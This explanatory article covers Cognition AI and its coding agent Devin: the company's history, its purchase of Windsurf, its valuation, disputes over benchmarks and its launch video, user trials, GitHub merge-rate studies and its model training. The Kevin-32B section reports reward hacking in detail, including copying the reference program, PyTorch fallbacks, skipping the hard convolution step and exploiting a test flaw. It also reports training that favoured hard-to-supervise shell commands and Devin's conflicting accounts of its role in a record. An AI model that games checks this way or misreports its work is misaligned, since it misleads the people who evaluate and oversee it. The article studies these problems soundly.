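# Cognition AI and its coding agent Devin

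## The company, Devin and the purchase of Windsurf

Cognition AI is a San Francisco company that makes Devin, a coding agent. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) to plan a software task, run commands, edit files and react to the results. The user describes a task in plain language, and Devin returns a finished code change for a person to check. Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer", and software developers soon disputed what it could do. In July 2025 the company bought Windsurf, the maker of a code editor. Investors valued Cognition at $78 billion in December 2026.

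### Founders and founding date

Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan founded Cognition and run it as chief executive, chief technology officer and chief product officer. All three won gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a yearly programming contest for school students. Wu won three and took first place in 2014. He left Harvard after two years and in 2017 co-founded Lunchclub, a professional networking service, where he was chief technology officer until 2022. Cognition says its founding team has ten olympiad golds and previously worked at companies including Google DeepMind, Waymo and Scale AI. Wu has argued that this background gives the company an edge because teaching a machine to program is a deep algorithmic problem.

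Cognition was probably founded in 2023, though sources differ. Some accounts give August and others November of that year, but the company's funding announcement, *Do it all with Devin* (2026), states "We started Cognition in 2024", and Microsoft, a business partner, also gives 2024. By 12 March 2024, Cognition already had a team of ten, a working product and $21 million from investors, which would be a lot to assemble in ten weeks. The 2024 date may refer to the public launch.

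### How Devin handles a task

Cognition's *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer* describes the current product as one that engineers can give work to from Slack, a workplace chat program. For example, if an online shop's engineers are discussing complaints that the basket keeps showing the old total after customers remove an item, one of them can tag Devin in the thread, and Devin reads it and starts work. A team can also set a rule so that a new ticket (an entry in its list of outstanding work) starts a session automatically.

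Devin first searches the shop's repository, which holds the project's code and the history of its changes. According to Cognition's *Devin 2.0* (2025), the engineer gets a list of relevant files and a preliminary plan within seconds, and can correct the plan before the work starts. For example, the plan might cover only the web page when the shop's server calculates the total. Since version 2.1 in May 2025, Devin has also shown a green, yellow or red mark for its confidence that it can complete the task.

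Devin works on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, usually in a data centre. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) lists the tools on it: a shell for typing commands, a code editor and a web browser. They run in a sandbox, an environment that keeps the work separate from other systems. The language model receives the task, the plan and the results so far, and produces a next step, such as a command that starts the shop's software. The machine runs the command and returns the output, often an error message, to the model for use in the following step. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, so the agent has to select which files and results to give it. In the example, this loop repeats until Devin has reproduced the wrong total, found the function that fails to recalculate it and changed that function.

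Devin then runs the project's tests, opens the shop in its own browser, removes an item from the basket and records a video of the result. The engineers receive a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. If a reviewer comments that the total is still wrong for customers with a discount code, Devin revises the change in response. Cognition introduced this exchange through review comments in December 2024. Normally, a person decides whether to merge the change.

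### From waitlist to Devin Bots

At the launch, Cognition offered only early access, with a waitlist. The claims it made that day, including a benchmark score and a filmed freelance job, drew most of the public argument over Devin in its first year. On 21 May 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Cognition in *What’s next* (2024). Microsoft would bring Devin to its customers for complex jobs such as moving old code to newer systems, and Devin would run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

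Devin went on general sale on 10 December 2024. It cost $500 a month for an engineering team of any size, according to AlternativeTo's *Devin is now generally available for engineering teams at $500/month* (2024), including the Slack connection, a Visual Studio Code extension and an interface through which a customer's other programs could call Devin. Customers were advised to use it for small bugs in the visible part of a website, first drafts of postponed work and limited tidying of existing code. They were also told to spell out the task in advance, explain how to test it and keep each session to about three hours.

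Cognition released Devin 2.0 on 3 April 2025, with a plan that started at $20. This was a monthly minimum, which paid for just under nine "Agent Compute Units", Cognition's measure of Devin's work, at $2.25 each. The technology news site VentureBeat called it a major price drop from the earlier $500, though that subscription had covered a whole team. By 25 September 2026 paid plans still started at $20 a month, according to Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents. It listed a free plan, Pro at $20, Max at $200 and a team plan from $80.

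Version 2.0 also gave each session its own code editor in the browser, so a user could run several Devins side by side and step into any of them to fix a line by hand. Two further tools helped users understand a large body of other people's code before any coding began. Devin Search answers questions about a customer's code and cites the relevant lines. Devin Wiki goes through the customer's repositories every couple of hours and writes documentation for them, with diagrams of how the parts fit together and links to the source. DeepWiki does similar work for public code. In May 2025 Cognition opened it to other AI programs, which can query it about any public repository on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

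In 2026 Cognition developed Devin to work for longer with fewer instructions. It added recurring sessions, each of which picks up where the previous one stopped, and let one Devin split a large task among several others, each on its own virtual machine. It launched Devin Bots on 17 November. Shao (2026) reported in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* that a Bot can oversee a software project for days or weeks, which puts it in competition with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet. Cognition (2026) gave examples two weeks later. Some Bots keep a company's Android app in step with its iPhone app. Others monitor a service's response time and keep it under 150 milliseconds for 99% of requests. Such a Bot has an ongoing responsibility rather than a single finished change to hand over, which makes human supervision harder to arrange than in the shop example.

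### Windsurf

Cognition bought Windsurf after the company had changed its name twice and a previous sale had failed. The company began in 2021 as Exafunction, which helped customers get more out of the graphics chips that run AI systems. By 2022, according to Cognition's *The Next Chapter*, it had switched to making AI extensions for code editors and renamed itself Codeium. A code editor, or IDE, is the application in which programmers write, run and debug code. In November 2024 Codeium launched its own editor, the Windsurf Editor, which had a built-in agent, and in April 2025 the company renamed itself Windsurf.

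In May 2025 OpenAI entered exclusive talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Early in June Anthropic, one of Windsurf's main suppliers, cut off nearly all of its direct access to the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that reports of the sale were the main reason, and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also cited a shortage of computing capacity. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf stopped offering those models to free and trial users unless they brought their own Anthropic account, and sold Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount as a substitute.

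The sale then fell through when OpenAI's exclusive period ran out. ITPro's *OpenAI's plan to acquire AI coding startup Windsurf ended in disaster* cites reports that tension between OpenAI and Microsoft was one cause. Google made its own deal on 11 July, as Garfinkle (2025) reported that day in *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*. Without buying the company, Google paid $2.4 billion in compensation and licence fees, hired the founders Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen along with senior researchers, and received a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. The deal was profitable for Windsurf's investors, who had put in $243 million according to Reuters' *Cognition AI to buy Windsurf, doubling down on AI-driven coding* (2025). Most of the staff stayed at Windsurf under Jeff Wang, the former head of business.

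On 14 July, three days after Google's announcement, Cognition signed an agreement to buy what remained of Windsurf for an undisclosed price. The purchase covered the product, brand, intellectual property and remaining staff. It also brought $82 million in annual recurring revenue and more than 350 corporate customers, according to Cognition figures reported by Verdict. Cognition promised that every Windsurf employee would share in the proceeds, and it waived the minimum service that start-ups usually require before staff own any of their shares. According to VentureBeat, Wang said in a video, "we're friends with Anthropic again".

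Within about three weeks of buying Windsurf, Cognition had laid off 30 of its staff and told the remaining 200 or so that they could leave with nine months' pay or stay and work at least six days or 80 hours a week. They had until 10 August to decide. "We don't believe in work-life balance", Wu wrote to them in an email. *‘We Don’t Believe in Work-Life Balance’* (Shibu, 2025) quoted the email from The Information, the news site that first reported the offer. Wu defended the policy in public the same week and said that Cognition warned recruits about its "extreme performance culture" before it hired them. That defence fits people who applied to Cognition better than people who joined through the purchase. The payment was generous, though, since a typical buyout starts at four weeks' pay and adds a week for each year of service. The hours were less unusual. *The Pulse #142* (Orosz, 2025) described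 weeks of 80 hours or more as becoming the norm at AI start-ups.

Windsurf kept its name for almost another year. On 2 June 2026 Cognition turned it into Devin Desktop. It opens on a board that shows all of a user's agents, both on the user's computer and in the cloud, with the code editor behind it. Cognition also replaced Windsurf's original agent, Cascade, with a rewritten one called Devin Local. Devin Desktop also runs competitors' agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Agent. In *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop* (2026), Cognition promises that these agents will have the same interface as Devin.

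### Valuation and revenue

Cognition's valuation rose more than 200-fold in less than three years. The table shows it alongside run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a company that takes in $10 million in a month has a run-rate of $120 million. The 2026 figures are Cognition's own, and the May 2025 figure is from The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation* (2026).

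| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | $350 million | – |
| April 2024 | $2 billion | – |
| March 2025 | $4 billion | $37 million (May 2025) |
| September 2025 | $10.2 billion | – |
| May 2026 | $26 billion | $492 million |
| September 2026 | $48 billion | almost $900 million |
| 3 December 2026 | $78 billion | above $1.4 billion |

Investors valued Cognition at 53 to 56 times its run-rate revenue in its three 2026 funding rounds. The multiple was about the same in December as in May, so nearly all of the rise in valuation came from sales growth.

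Some of Cognition's earlier growth came from buying Windsurf. The Next Web describes the rise from $37 million to $492 million as a 13-fold increase in twelve months, but Cognition bought Windsurf during that period, and Windsurf's $82 million in revenue was more than twice Cognition's own run-rate shortly before. Measured against the two companies' combined revenue of about $119 million, the increase was roughly fourfold, which is still fast. Revenue nearly tripled again between May and December 2026 without a similar purchase.

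Despite this growth, it remains unclear why Cognition needs so much capital. In November 2026, when Bloomberg reported talks about raising $2 billion or more, Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry's spending, asked "Why does this company need $5bn". Dina (2026), in *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn*, reported his question and noted that Cognition had already raised more than $3 billion that year, so his figure probably combines the two amounts. The final round brought in over $3 billion, taking the year's total past $6 billion.

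Cognition said it would use the December money for agents that act as a team of coworkers and for the security of its customers' software. In May the company had spoken of refining its models and perhaps buying other companies, and Wu said the funds allowed it to remain independent. Cognition gave no amounts for any of these aims. It did not publish its costs or its profit or loss with the September and December rounds, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the capital pays for current operations and how much is a reserve. Other sceptics doubt the product itself. The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* (2026) quotes the developer George Hotz, who counted AI agents among "the most costly mistakes" in the history of software development.

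### Rivals and suppliers

Devin's main competitors are Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, a code editor with its own agents. Several of them belong to companies far larger than Cognition. Copilot already had 1.8 million paying subscribers in May 2024, when Microsoft announced its partnership with Cognition. SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in 2026 and, according to Dina, reportedly approached Cognition about a takeover days after that deal closed.

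Anthropic and OpenAI are also Cognition's suppliers. Devin ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models in its first year, and it now runs on a mix of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cognition's own SWE series. Wu answers the worry about relying on these suppliers by arguing that the value lies in the agent, meaning the planning and execution built around a model. He also argues that as models from different companies compete, a firm that can combine them will serve customers better than a firm tied to one. The Next Web points out that this strategy depends on models becoming interchangeable and on OpenAI and Anthropic not building agents as good as Devin.

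Cognition's experience partly supports the argument. In September 2025 the company rebuilt Devin around a new Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition reported that the new version ran twice as fast and scored 12% better on its internal tests. The company could adopt a supplier's improved model at once, as Wu's strategy requires. But the models are not yet interchangeable, because Cognition had to rebuild Devin to use the new one.

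Before June 2025, Anthropic sold Claude to Windsurf even though Windsurf's editor competed with Claude Code. It withdrew most of that supply because OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Cognition competes with Claude Code just as directly, but it got the new Claude model in September. Wu's insistence on independence therefore has a practical side, since Devin could lose its Claude models if Cognition were sold to one of Anthropic's rivals.

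## What benchmarks, trials and records of use show about Devin

When Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024, Wu wrote that it could do engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". Short videos showed Devin building and publishing a website, preparing another AI model for training and fixing bugs in open-source projects. Cognition chose the videos, so they show Devin at its best. Two of the launch claims were specific enough for outsiders to check: that Devin had achieved a certain score on a public benchmark, and that it had completed "real jobs on Upwork", a website where clients hire freelancers.

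### The SWE-bench score

SWE-bench, a test that researchers published in 2023, consists of 2,294 issues (bug reports or requests for changes) from popular Python projects on GitHub. The projects' developers had already merged a fix for each issue, along with a unit test, a short program that checks one piece of the software's behaviour. That test failed before the fix and passed after it. A system taking SWE-bench gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if all the unit tests pass after its own change.

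Devin fixed 79 of 570 randomly chosen issues, or 13.86%, according to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). It had up to 45 minutes for each, got no human help and was not told which files to edit. Cognition removed later versions of the code from Devin's copy so it could not look up the real fix, and staff inspected the successful runs for answers copied from the internet. The company also published Devin's edits.

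Devin's rate of 13.86% on a sample of 570 has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so its rate on the whole benchmark was probably between 11% and 17% (a 95% confidence interval).

Chance cannot explain the gap between Devin and the earlier systems in Wu's announcement, but the systems were tested under different conditions. The best earlier results came from Anthropic's Claude 2, which fixed 1.96% of issues when a separate search program chose the files to edit and 4.80% when the testers named the right files. Claude 2 could not run code in either case, while Devin could run tests, read the errors and try again. In one issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the bug report included a faulty line of code as a proposed fix. Devin copied the line, ran a test, got an error and corrected it. Retrying probably helped a lot, since 72% of Devin's successes took more than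 ten minutes. Cognition conceded that neither baseline was "strictly comparable" and used the stronger one, 4.80%, in its chart, although the launch announcement had led with 1.96%.

In a further experiment, Cognition gave Devin the unit tests in advance, and it fixed 23% of 100 sampled issues. Many engineers write tests first, so the set-up is realistic, but the score is not comparable with those of systems that never saw the tests. With a sample of 100 issues, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

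In early April 2024, about three weeks after Devin's launch, researchers at Princeton University released SWE-agent, a free, open-source program that let OpenAI's GPT-4 search, edit and run code. It solved about 12% of the full benchmark, within the margin of error of Devin's score. By then other developers had started OpenDevin (now OpenHands) and Devika as open replacements for Devin. SWE-agent's result suggests that much of Devin's advance came from letting a language model use real tools in a loop, an approach competitors could copy quickly.

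In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a smaller version of the benchmark, had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the unit tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Cognition had noticed early signs of both problems in 2024. Its report said that the models behind Devin had trained on code from the projects used in the benchmark, and that a system could pass one issue only by guessing the exact wording of an error message. Unit tests also cannot show whether a maintainer would want the change, which Cognition's later benchmark, FrontierCode, is meant to measure.

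### The Upwork video

In the Upwork film, Devin writes and debugs code to run a computer-vision model, then compiles a report on the results. In April 2024 Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, published a video that went through the film step by step. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* describes his three main objections.

The client wanted "detailed instructions" for running the model on EC2, Amazon's rental service for computers, not a report. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the job description, which did not mention the instructions, and told it to work out the rest. The film also showed Devin finding and repairing a bug, but in a file that Devin had created and that was not in the client's repository. The film made the work look quick, although time stamps in the chat ran over many hours and into the next day.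 Brown took about 30 minutes to do what the client had asked for. The repository already contained instructions, which worked after he changed one line.

The mismatch with the client's request is the most serious objection, because a freelancer is paid to deliver what the client ordered. But it counts more against Cognition's description of the film than against Devin, which never received the full request and might or might not have managed it. The objection about time is weaker, because an agent that works unattended overnight can still be useful if its result is quick to check. Brown uses AI coding tools himself, but he pointed out that Cognition had invited viewers to watch Devin get paid for its work, which the film does not show. Developers who discussed his video complained that Cognition had not responded to it.

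### Trials by users

Detailed trials by outsiders began to appear around the time Devin went on general sale in December 2024. The best known comes from Answer.AI, a research and development lab whose staff gave Devin 20 tasks over a month. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reports 14 failures, 3 successes and 3 unclear results. The tasks break down as follows.

| Kind of task | Successes | Failures | Unclear |
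|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 3 |

In the first task, Devin successfully copied data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. This took about an hour, but only a few minutes of a person's time. Devin then got stuck on the structure of Google Scholar's web pages while trying to collect an author's 25 most recent papers, a task that looked no harder. The team also asked it to put several applications in one deployment on Railway, a hosting service that does not allow this. Devin tried for more than a day and invented features that Railway does not have.

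The team found no pattern that would have let them predict which tasks would succeed. This may matter more to users than the low success rate, because they can't hold back the work Devin will fail at if they can't tell which work that is. They have to check everything and will sometimes lose hours on an attempt that cannot be saved. One team member spent several hours on Devin's version of a new database check before giving up and writing it himself in about 90 minutes. The table does show one possible pattern, since none of the nine tasks on existing code succeeded. But with only three successes in all, this would happen by chance about one time in seven.

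Three successes in twenty tasks are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%. The same people chose the tasks and judged the outcomes, and several tasks depended on Answer.AI's internal tools, which Devin handled badly even with documentation. A team with more ordinary software might have had more success. Still, a second small trial had similar results. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) describes how an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI gave Devin ten tasks on a chat application, at a total cost of $212. Devin fully completed one, the simplest, and partly completed another.

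Four months later, the same engineer had changed his mind about Devin's worth, but less so about its ability. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (tuliren, 2025) compares using Devin to having three to five interns per engineer, with five about the limit because the engineer still had to finish the interns' work. He had also started paying for Devin on his personal projects, but wrote that AI agents still failed when a task became slightly more complex, such as upgrading ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code. Devin may have improved in those months, or he may have learned which tasks to give it. Cognition has since rebuilt Devin around newer models, so the failure rates from that winter do not describe the current product.

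### Pull requests on GitHub

Much more evidence comes from GitHub, where anyone can see which of Devin's pull requests public projects have merged. A dataset called AIDev collects such requests from several coding agents. Three studies of it report Devin's merge rate, the share of its closed pull requests that projects accepted, for projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers only requests that drew a review or comment from someone other than their creator. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly all closed requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers Python projects and follows them for longer.

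| Study | Devin's requests | Devin | GitHub Copilot | OpenAI Codex | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinna and colleagues | 2,252, to July 2025 | 61.6% | 68.0% | 77.9% | – |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 4,673, to August 2025 | 55.5% | 55.0% | 85.8% | 82.6% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 1,355, to November 2025 | 37.8% | 69.4% | 90.0% | about 85% |

Devin's rate varies so much between studies partly because a few projects can make up much of a sample. The 1,355 requests in the Python study went to only 50 projects. When Mazloomzadeh and colleagues adjusted statistically for differences between projects, their estimate for Devin rose to 43.0%, still the lowest of five agents.

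The most favourable finding for Devin is that projects merged a growing share of its pull requests. Pinna and colleagues fitted a straight line to each agent's weekly merge rate, and Devin's rose by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, from about 60% to about 80%. The fit was loose, and the line accounts for about a third of the variation from week to week (R² = 0.34). No other agent showed a steady rise, but the data covered the others for only 11 to 19 weeks. Over the last eleven weeks taken together, projects merged 68.0% of Devin's requests rather than 80%, which suggests that they merged a smaller share in its busier weeks.

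The cause of the rise is also uncertain. Cognition released Devin 2.0 during the period, but users may also have learned to give Devin more suitable work. Pinna and colleagues point out that Devin took on a larger share of new features, which they class as harder, so its real improvement could be greater than the trend suggests. But Devin did worst at fixing bugs, where projects merged 45.6% of its requests against 83.0% for Codex, so if new features displaced bug fixes, its average would have risen without any improvement in the agent. In a project called instructor, a maintainer had to tell Devin twice to leave a certain file alone before merging an early request, but merged a later one with hardly any discussion, which fits both explanations.

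Rankings of the agents are less reliable than they look because the agents open pull requests in different ways. Qi, Li and colleagues note in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) that Devin and Copilot use their own bot accounts, so another person decides on each merge. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open requests from the account of the person using them, who usually merges the change and can discard a poor attempt before anyone else sees it. Devin is therefore most fairly compared with Copilot, and their merge rates are close. The rates were almost equal in the data of Nakashima and colleagues and equal in the last eleven weeks of Pinna and colleagues' data. In the Python study, the gap was not statistically significant after the adjustment. Copilot did, however, do better on bug fixes.

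Devin also automatically closes pull requests that have been idle for a week. Inactivity accounted for 32.1% of the 109 rejections of Devin's work that Nakashima and colleagues read, compared with 2.8% for human developers. Excluding that share of Devin's rejections would raise its merge rate in their data from 55.5% to about 65%. That estimate is probably too generous, since maintainers may have ignored some of those requests because they did not want them.

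A merge does not prove that the code is good. Qi and colleagues examined changes that agents had proposed to make software faster. In one, Devin reported cutting a calculation in the booking program Cal.com from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Maintainers merged it after 1.1 hours, and none reported repeating the measurement. When Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged changes from various agents, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs that the project's tests did not cover. The best predictor of a merge was the project's history with agents. Acceptance was 33% in projects that had rarely merged agents' earlier requests and 84% in projects that usually had.

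The evidence on ordinary bugs is more reassuring. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged requests from agents with the same number from people and found that the agents' code was no more likely to introduce defects. But Devin wrote only about 7% of the merged agent requests in their data, so the result mostly reflects other agents.

All of these studies end in 2025 and cover only public projects. Amplifying counts about 161,000 public pull requests by Devin, but not those in companies' private repositories, where Cognition's large customers do their work.

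### Customers and Cognition's own code

Most of the available figures on private use come from Cognition. In its December 2026 funding announcement, Cognition wrote that Citi had deployed Devin across 14,000 engineers and was saving 30% of its spending on technology vendors, a return of more than 20 times the cost. It also named Goldman Sachs as a customer but gave no results. The Citi deployment is strong evidence that a large bank considers Devin useful and safe enough for wide use. The savings figure is harder to interpret because Cognition did not specify which vendors' bills the 30% refers to or how much Citi would have saved anyway, and a bank can cut such bills by ending contracts or bargaining harder. The number of engineers with access does not show how much of Devin's work they keep.

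Cognition also quoted an engineer at the recruiting company Mercor who put his productivity gain at 10 to 15 times or more. People judge their own productivity poorly. In an experiment by the research organisation METR, which Pinna and colleagues cite, experienced developers worked 19% slower with AI tools but believed they were faster. Those tools were older than today's, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to be wary of such estimates. Continued use is better evidence. Cognition said the number of Devin pull requests merged each day had grown by 95% since September 2026. Customers are unlikely to send that much more work to an agent that wastes their time, though new customers could account for much of the growth, and the figure excludes rejected pull requests.

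Cognition's own engineers use Devin heavily. In May 2026, Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* stated that Devin committed (recorded in the project's history) 89% of the code from the company's engineers. Agents in Windsurf committed the rest. A chart reproduced by The Decoder puts Devin's share at 13% in December 2025, and a16z, an investor in Cognition, later put it at more than 90% in *Investing in Cognition*. Wu had expected faster progress, forecasting in 2025 that Devin would write half of the company's code that year, according to AIM Research's *Our AI engineer is set to write 50% of the company’s code*.

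A jump from 13% to 89% in five months probably reflects both a better agent and a change in how Cognition's engineers work. If they had previously used Windsurf's agents for much of their code, moving that work to Devin would raise its share even if they still wrote as much by hand. The figure also leaves out the human work of choosing tasks, correcting plans and reviewing results. Cognition's engineers know Devin better than any customer and can change it when it fails, so other companies are unlikely to see the same share.

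In September 2026 Eric Lu, a Cognition engineer, set a mathematical record by factoring RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a set of public challenges. Devin's part in the work is disputed. Factoring the number meant finding the two primes that multiply to give it, and the security of RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on how hard this is. The previous record, RSA-250, had stood since February 2020, according to Gudipati's *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). RSA-260 has 862 bits, according to Cook's *New RSA number factored*, and the numbers that protect real communications are far larger.

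Scientific American reported that Lu had "seemingly" used no AI, but added that Devin had produced conflicting accounts. Cognition's post about the record describes a program for graphics chips that Lu developed and ran with Devin's help. Both reports could be true if Lu relied on known mathematics and left much of the programming to Devin. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying the two primes, but doing so does not show how much of the work Devin did.

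## How Cognition trains and tests its own models

Cognition buys models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it also trains its own. It starts with a base model, a language model that another company has released, and trains it further, mainly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored best. Sometimes a model can score well without doing the task, and training then reinforces that behavior instead. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it happened in one of Cognition's earliest experiments.

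### Kevin-32B

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics chip. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Kernels suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check a kernel's answer and time it. Each task came with a reference program in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and the model had to write an equivalent in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. A correct kernel received the score

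S = 0.3 + (baseline time / kernel time)

and an incorrect one received 0. The baseline time is how long the reference program takes, so a correct kernel that is equally fast scores 1.3 and one that is twice as fast scores 2.3. The fixed 0.3 was a compromise. When the team raised it to 1, the model concentrated on correct kernels and neglected speed. When they gave points for code that merely compiled, the model wrote code that compiled but was not necessarily correct.

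The base model was QwQ-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. During training, the model made four successive attempts at each task and received the error messages and timings after each one. The reward for each attempt was its own score plus 40% of the next attempt's score, 16% of the one after that, and so on, so a failed attempt could still earn a reward if it led to a good kernel.

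The team then tested Kevin on 100 tasks it had not been trained on. Each model had 16 runs per task, with eight attempts in each run. A run counted as correct if any of its kernels was correct. Its speed was the speed of its fastest correct kernel relative to PyTorch, or zero if no kernel was correct.

| Model | Correct, best of 16 runs | Correct, average run | Speed, best of 16 runs | Speed, average run |
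|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (base model) | 56% | 11% | 0.53x | 0.08x |
| Trained on single attempts | 82% | 45% | 0.85x | 0.35x |
| Kevin | 82% | 46% | 1.10x | 0.40x |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 38% | 22% | 0.78x | 0.27x |

The paper's main figures, 82% and 1.10x, describe the best of 128 kernels for each task. Even by that measure, Kevin beat PyTorch on only 43% of the tasks. Training on several attempts in a row produced faster kernels than training on single attempts, but the kernels were not correct more often.

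In earlier experiments with smaller models, the team had often seen the model copy the reference program. A copy is correct and as fast as the original, so it scores about 1.3. The training method compares each attempt with the others on the same task:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely in future. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts fail and one copies. The average score is about 0.08 and the standard deviation about 0.31, so the copy has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. A lone success in a group of 16 always gets about 3.9, whatever its score. If half the attempts had succeeded with equal scores, each success would get only 1. A slow but honest kernel would also get 3.9 if it were the only success, but a weak model hardly ever writes an honest kernel that works, so the training mostly reinforces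 copies.

The team therefore switched to QwQ-32B, which could write some correct kernels from the start. They also gave a score of zero to answers that called PyTorch's ready-made versions of the operations, and to two disguised forms of copying. Some programs ran a faulty kernel and fell back on PyTorch when it failed, and others inherited the reference program's code without repeating it.

The stronger model found a subtler hack. Some tasks required it to fuse several operations into one kernel, which can save time. It fused only the simple ones, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and left the convolution, the step that takes the most computation, to PyTorch. The team responded with a stricter check that gave a score of zero to any answer that still used PyTorch operators. They also fixed a flaw in the test program. It had run the reference program just before the kernel and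 left that program's answer in memory, so a kernel that computed only part of the result could pass.

Baronio and colleagues write that reward hacking typically arises when a task is too hard for the model. The copying fits this explanation well. The second hack fits it too, since the model did the easy operations and skipped the hard one. This suggests that a better base model would still hack rewards, but on harder tasks.

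Training for too long also made the model produce repetitive nonsense. QwQ-32B always opens its reasoning with "Okay," but after about 40 training steps, variants such as "Okay Amigos" appeared. These became more common about 15 steps before the nonsense began, which gave the team a useful warning.

### From SWE-1 to SWE-1.6

Cognition's main models belong to the SWE series, which Windsurf started with SWE-1 before Cognition bought the company. Cognition's first additions were designed mainly for speed. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) reported that Cognition's agents often spent more than 60% of their first turn looking for relevant code. SWE-grep does only this search, running up to eight searches at once over at most four rounds, then passes a list of files and line numbers to the main model. Its training reward measured how well the list matched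 the correct one. The reward penalised irrelevant files more than missing ones because irrelevant files take up the main model's limited context window.

Small versions of SWE-grep soon learned to make the maximum number of searches, but they did so partly by repeating searches. Cognition then scaled the training signal so that a model first learned to use a few searches well. On a set of hard SWE-bench tasks, an agent with SWE-grep solved as many tasks as an agent without it, and took less time.

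SWE-1.5 followed on 29 October 2025. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025), it produced up to 950 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on chips from Cerebras, 13 times as many as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Introducing SWE-1.5* that Cognition did not name the open model on which it built SWE-1.5. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much of SWE-1.5's ability came from Cognition's training.

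SWE-1.6 used the same base model as SWE-1.5 but about 100 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning. According to Cerebras, SWE-1.6 scored 50.4% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, compared with 40.1% for SWE-1.5. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the extra training also had unwanted effects. The preview version reasoned in loops and checked its own work too often. It also learned to search with shell commands instead of its simpler tools, because the commands solved tasks faster. Long commands are harder for a person to follow, and users had to approve one every 10 to 20 seconds. The reward counted solved tasks, so the training did not favor work that was easy to supervise. Cerebras says the looping had decreased by the model's release in April 2026.

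### What the recent models add

Since July 2026 Cognition has disclosed which base models it uses, so readers can compare their scores before and after Cognition's training. Kimi K2.7 and K3 come from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Inkling-Small from the American company Thinking Machines. The scores in the table are from FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark.

| Model | Released | Base model | FrontierCode version | Base model's score | Cognition's score |
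|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 | 8 July 2026 | Kimi K2.7 | 1.1 | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| SWE-2 | 10 September 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| SWE-2 Flash | 4 November 2026 | Inkling-Small | 2.0 | 3.2% | 24.0% |
| SWE-2.1 | 24 November 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 17.7% | 41.3% |

Moonshot had already put both Kimi models through extensive reinforcement learning. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) argue that the models' further gains are evidence against a ceiling on such training. SWE-2.1 supports their argument, since it scored about 17 points higher than SWE-2 from the same base model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) attributes this to a wider range of tasks and a training method that stayed stable for much longer. Part of SWE-2 Flash's large gain, however, may come from the few trillion tokens of articles, code and other text that Cognition trained it on before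 reinforcement learning.
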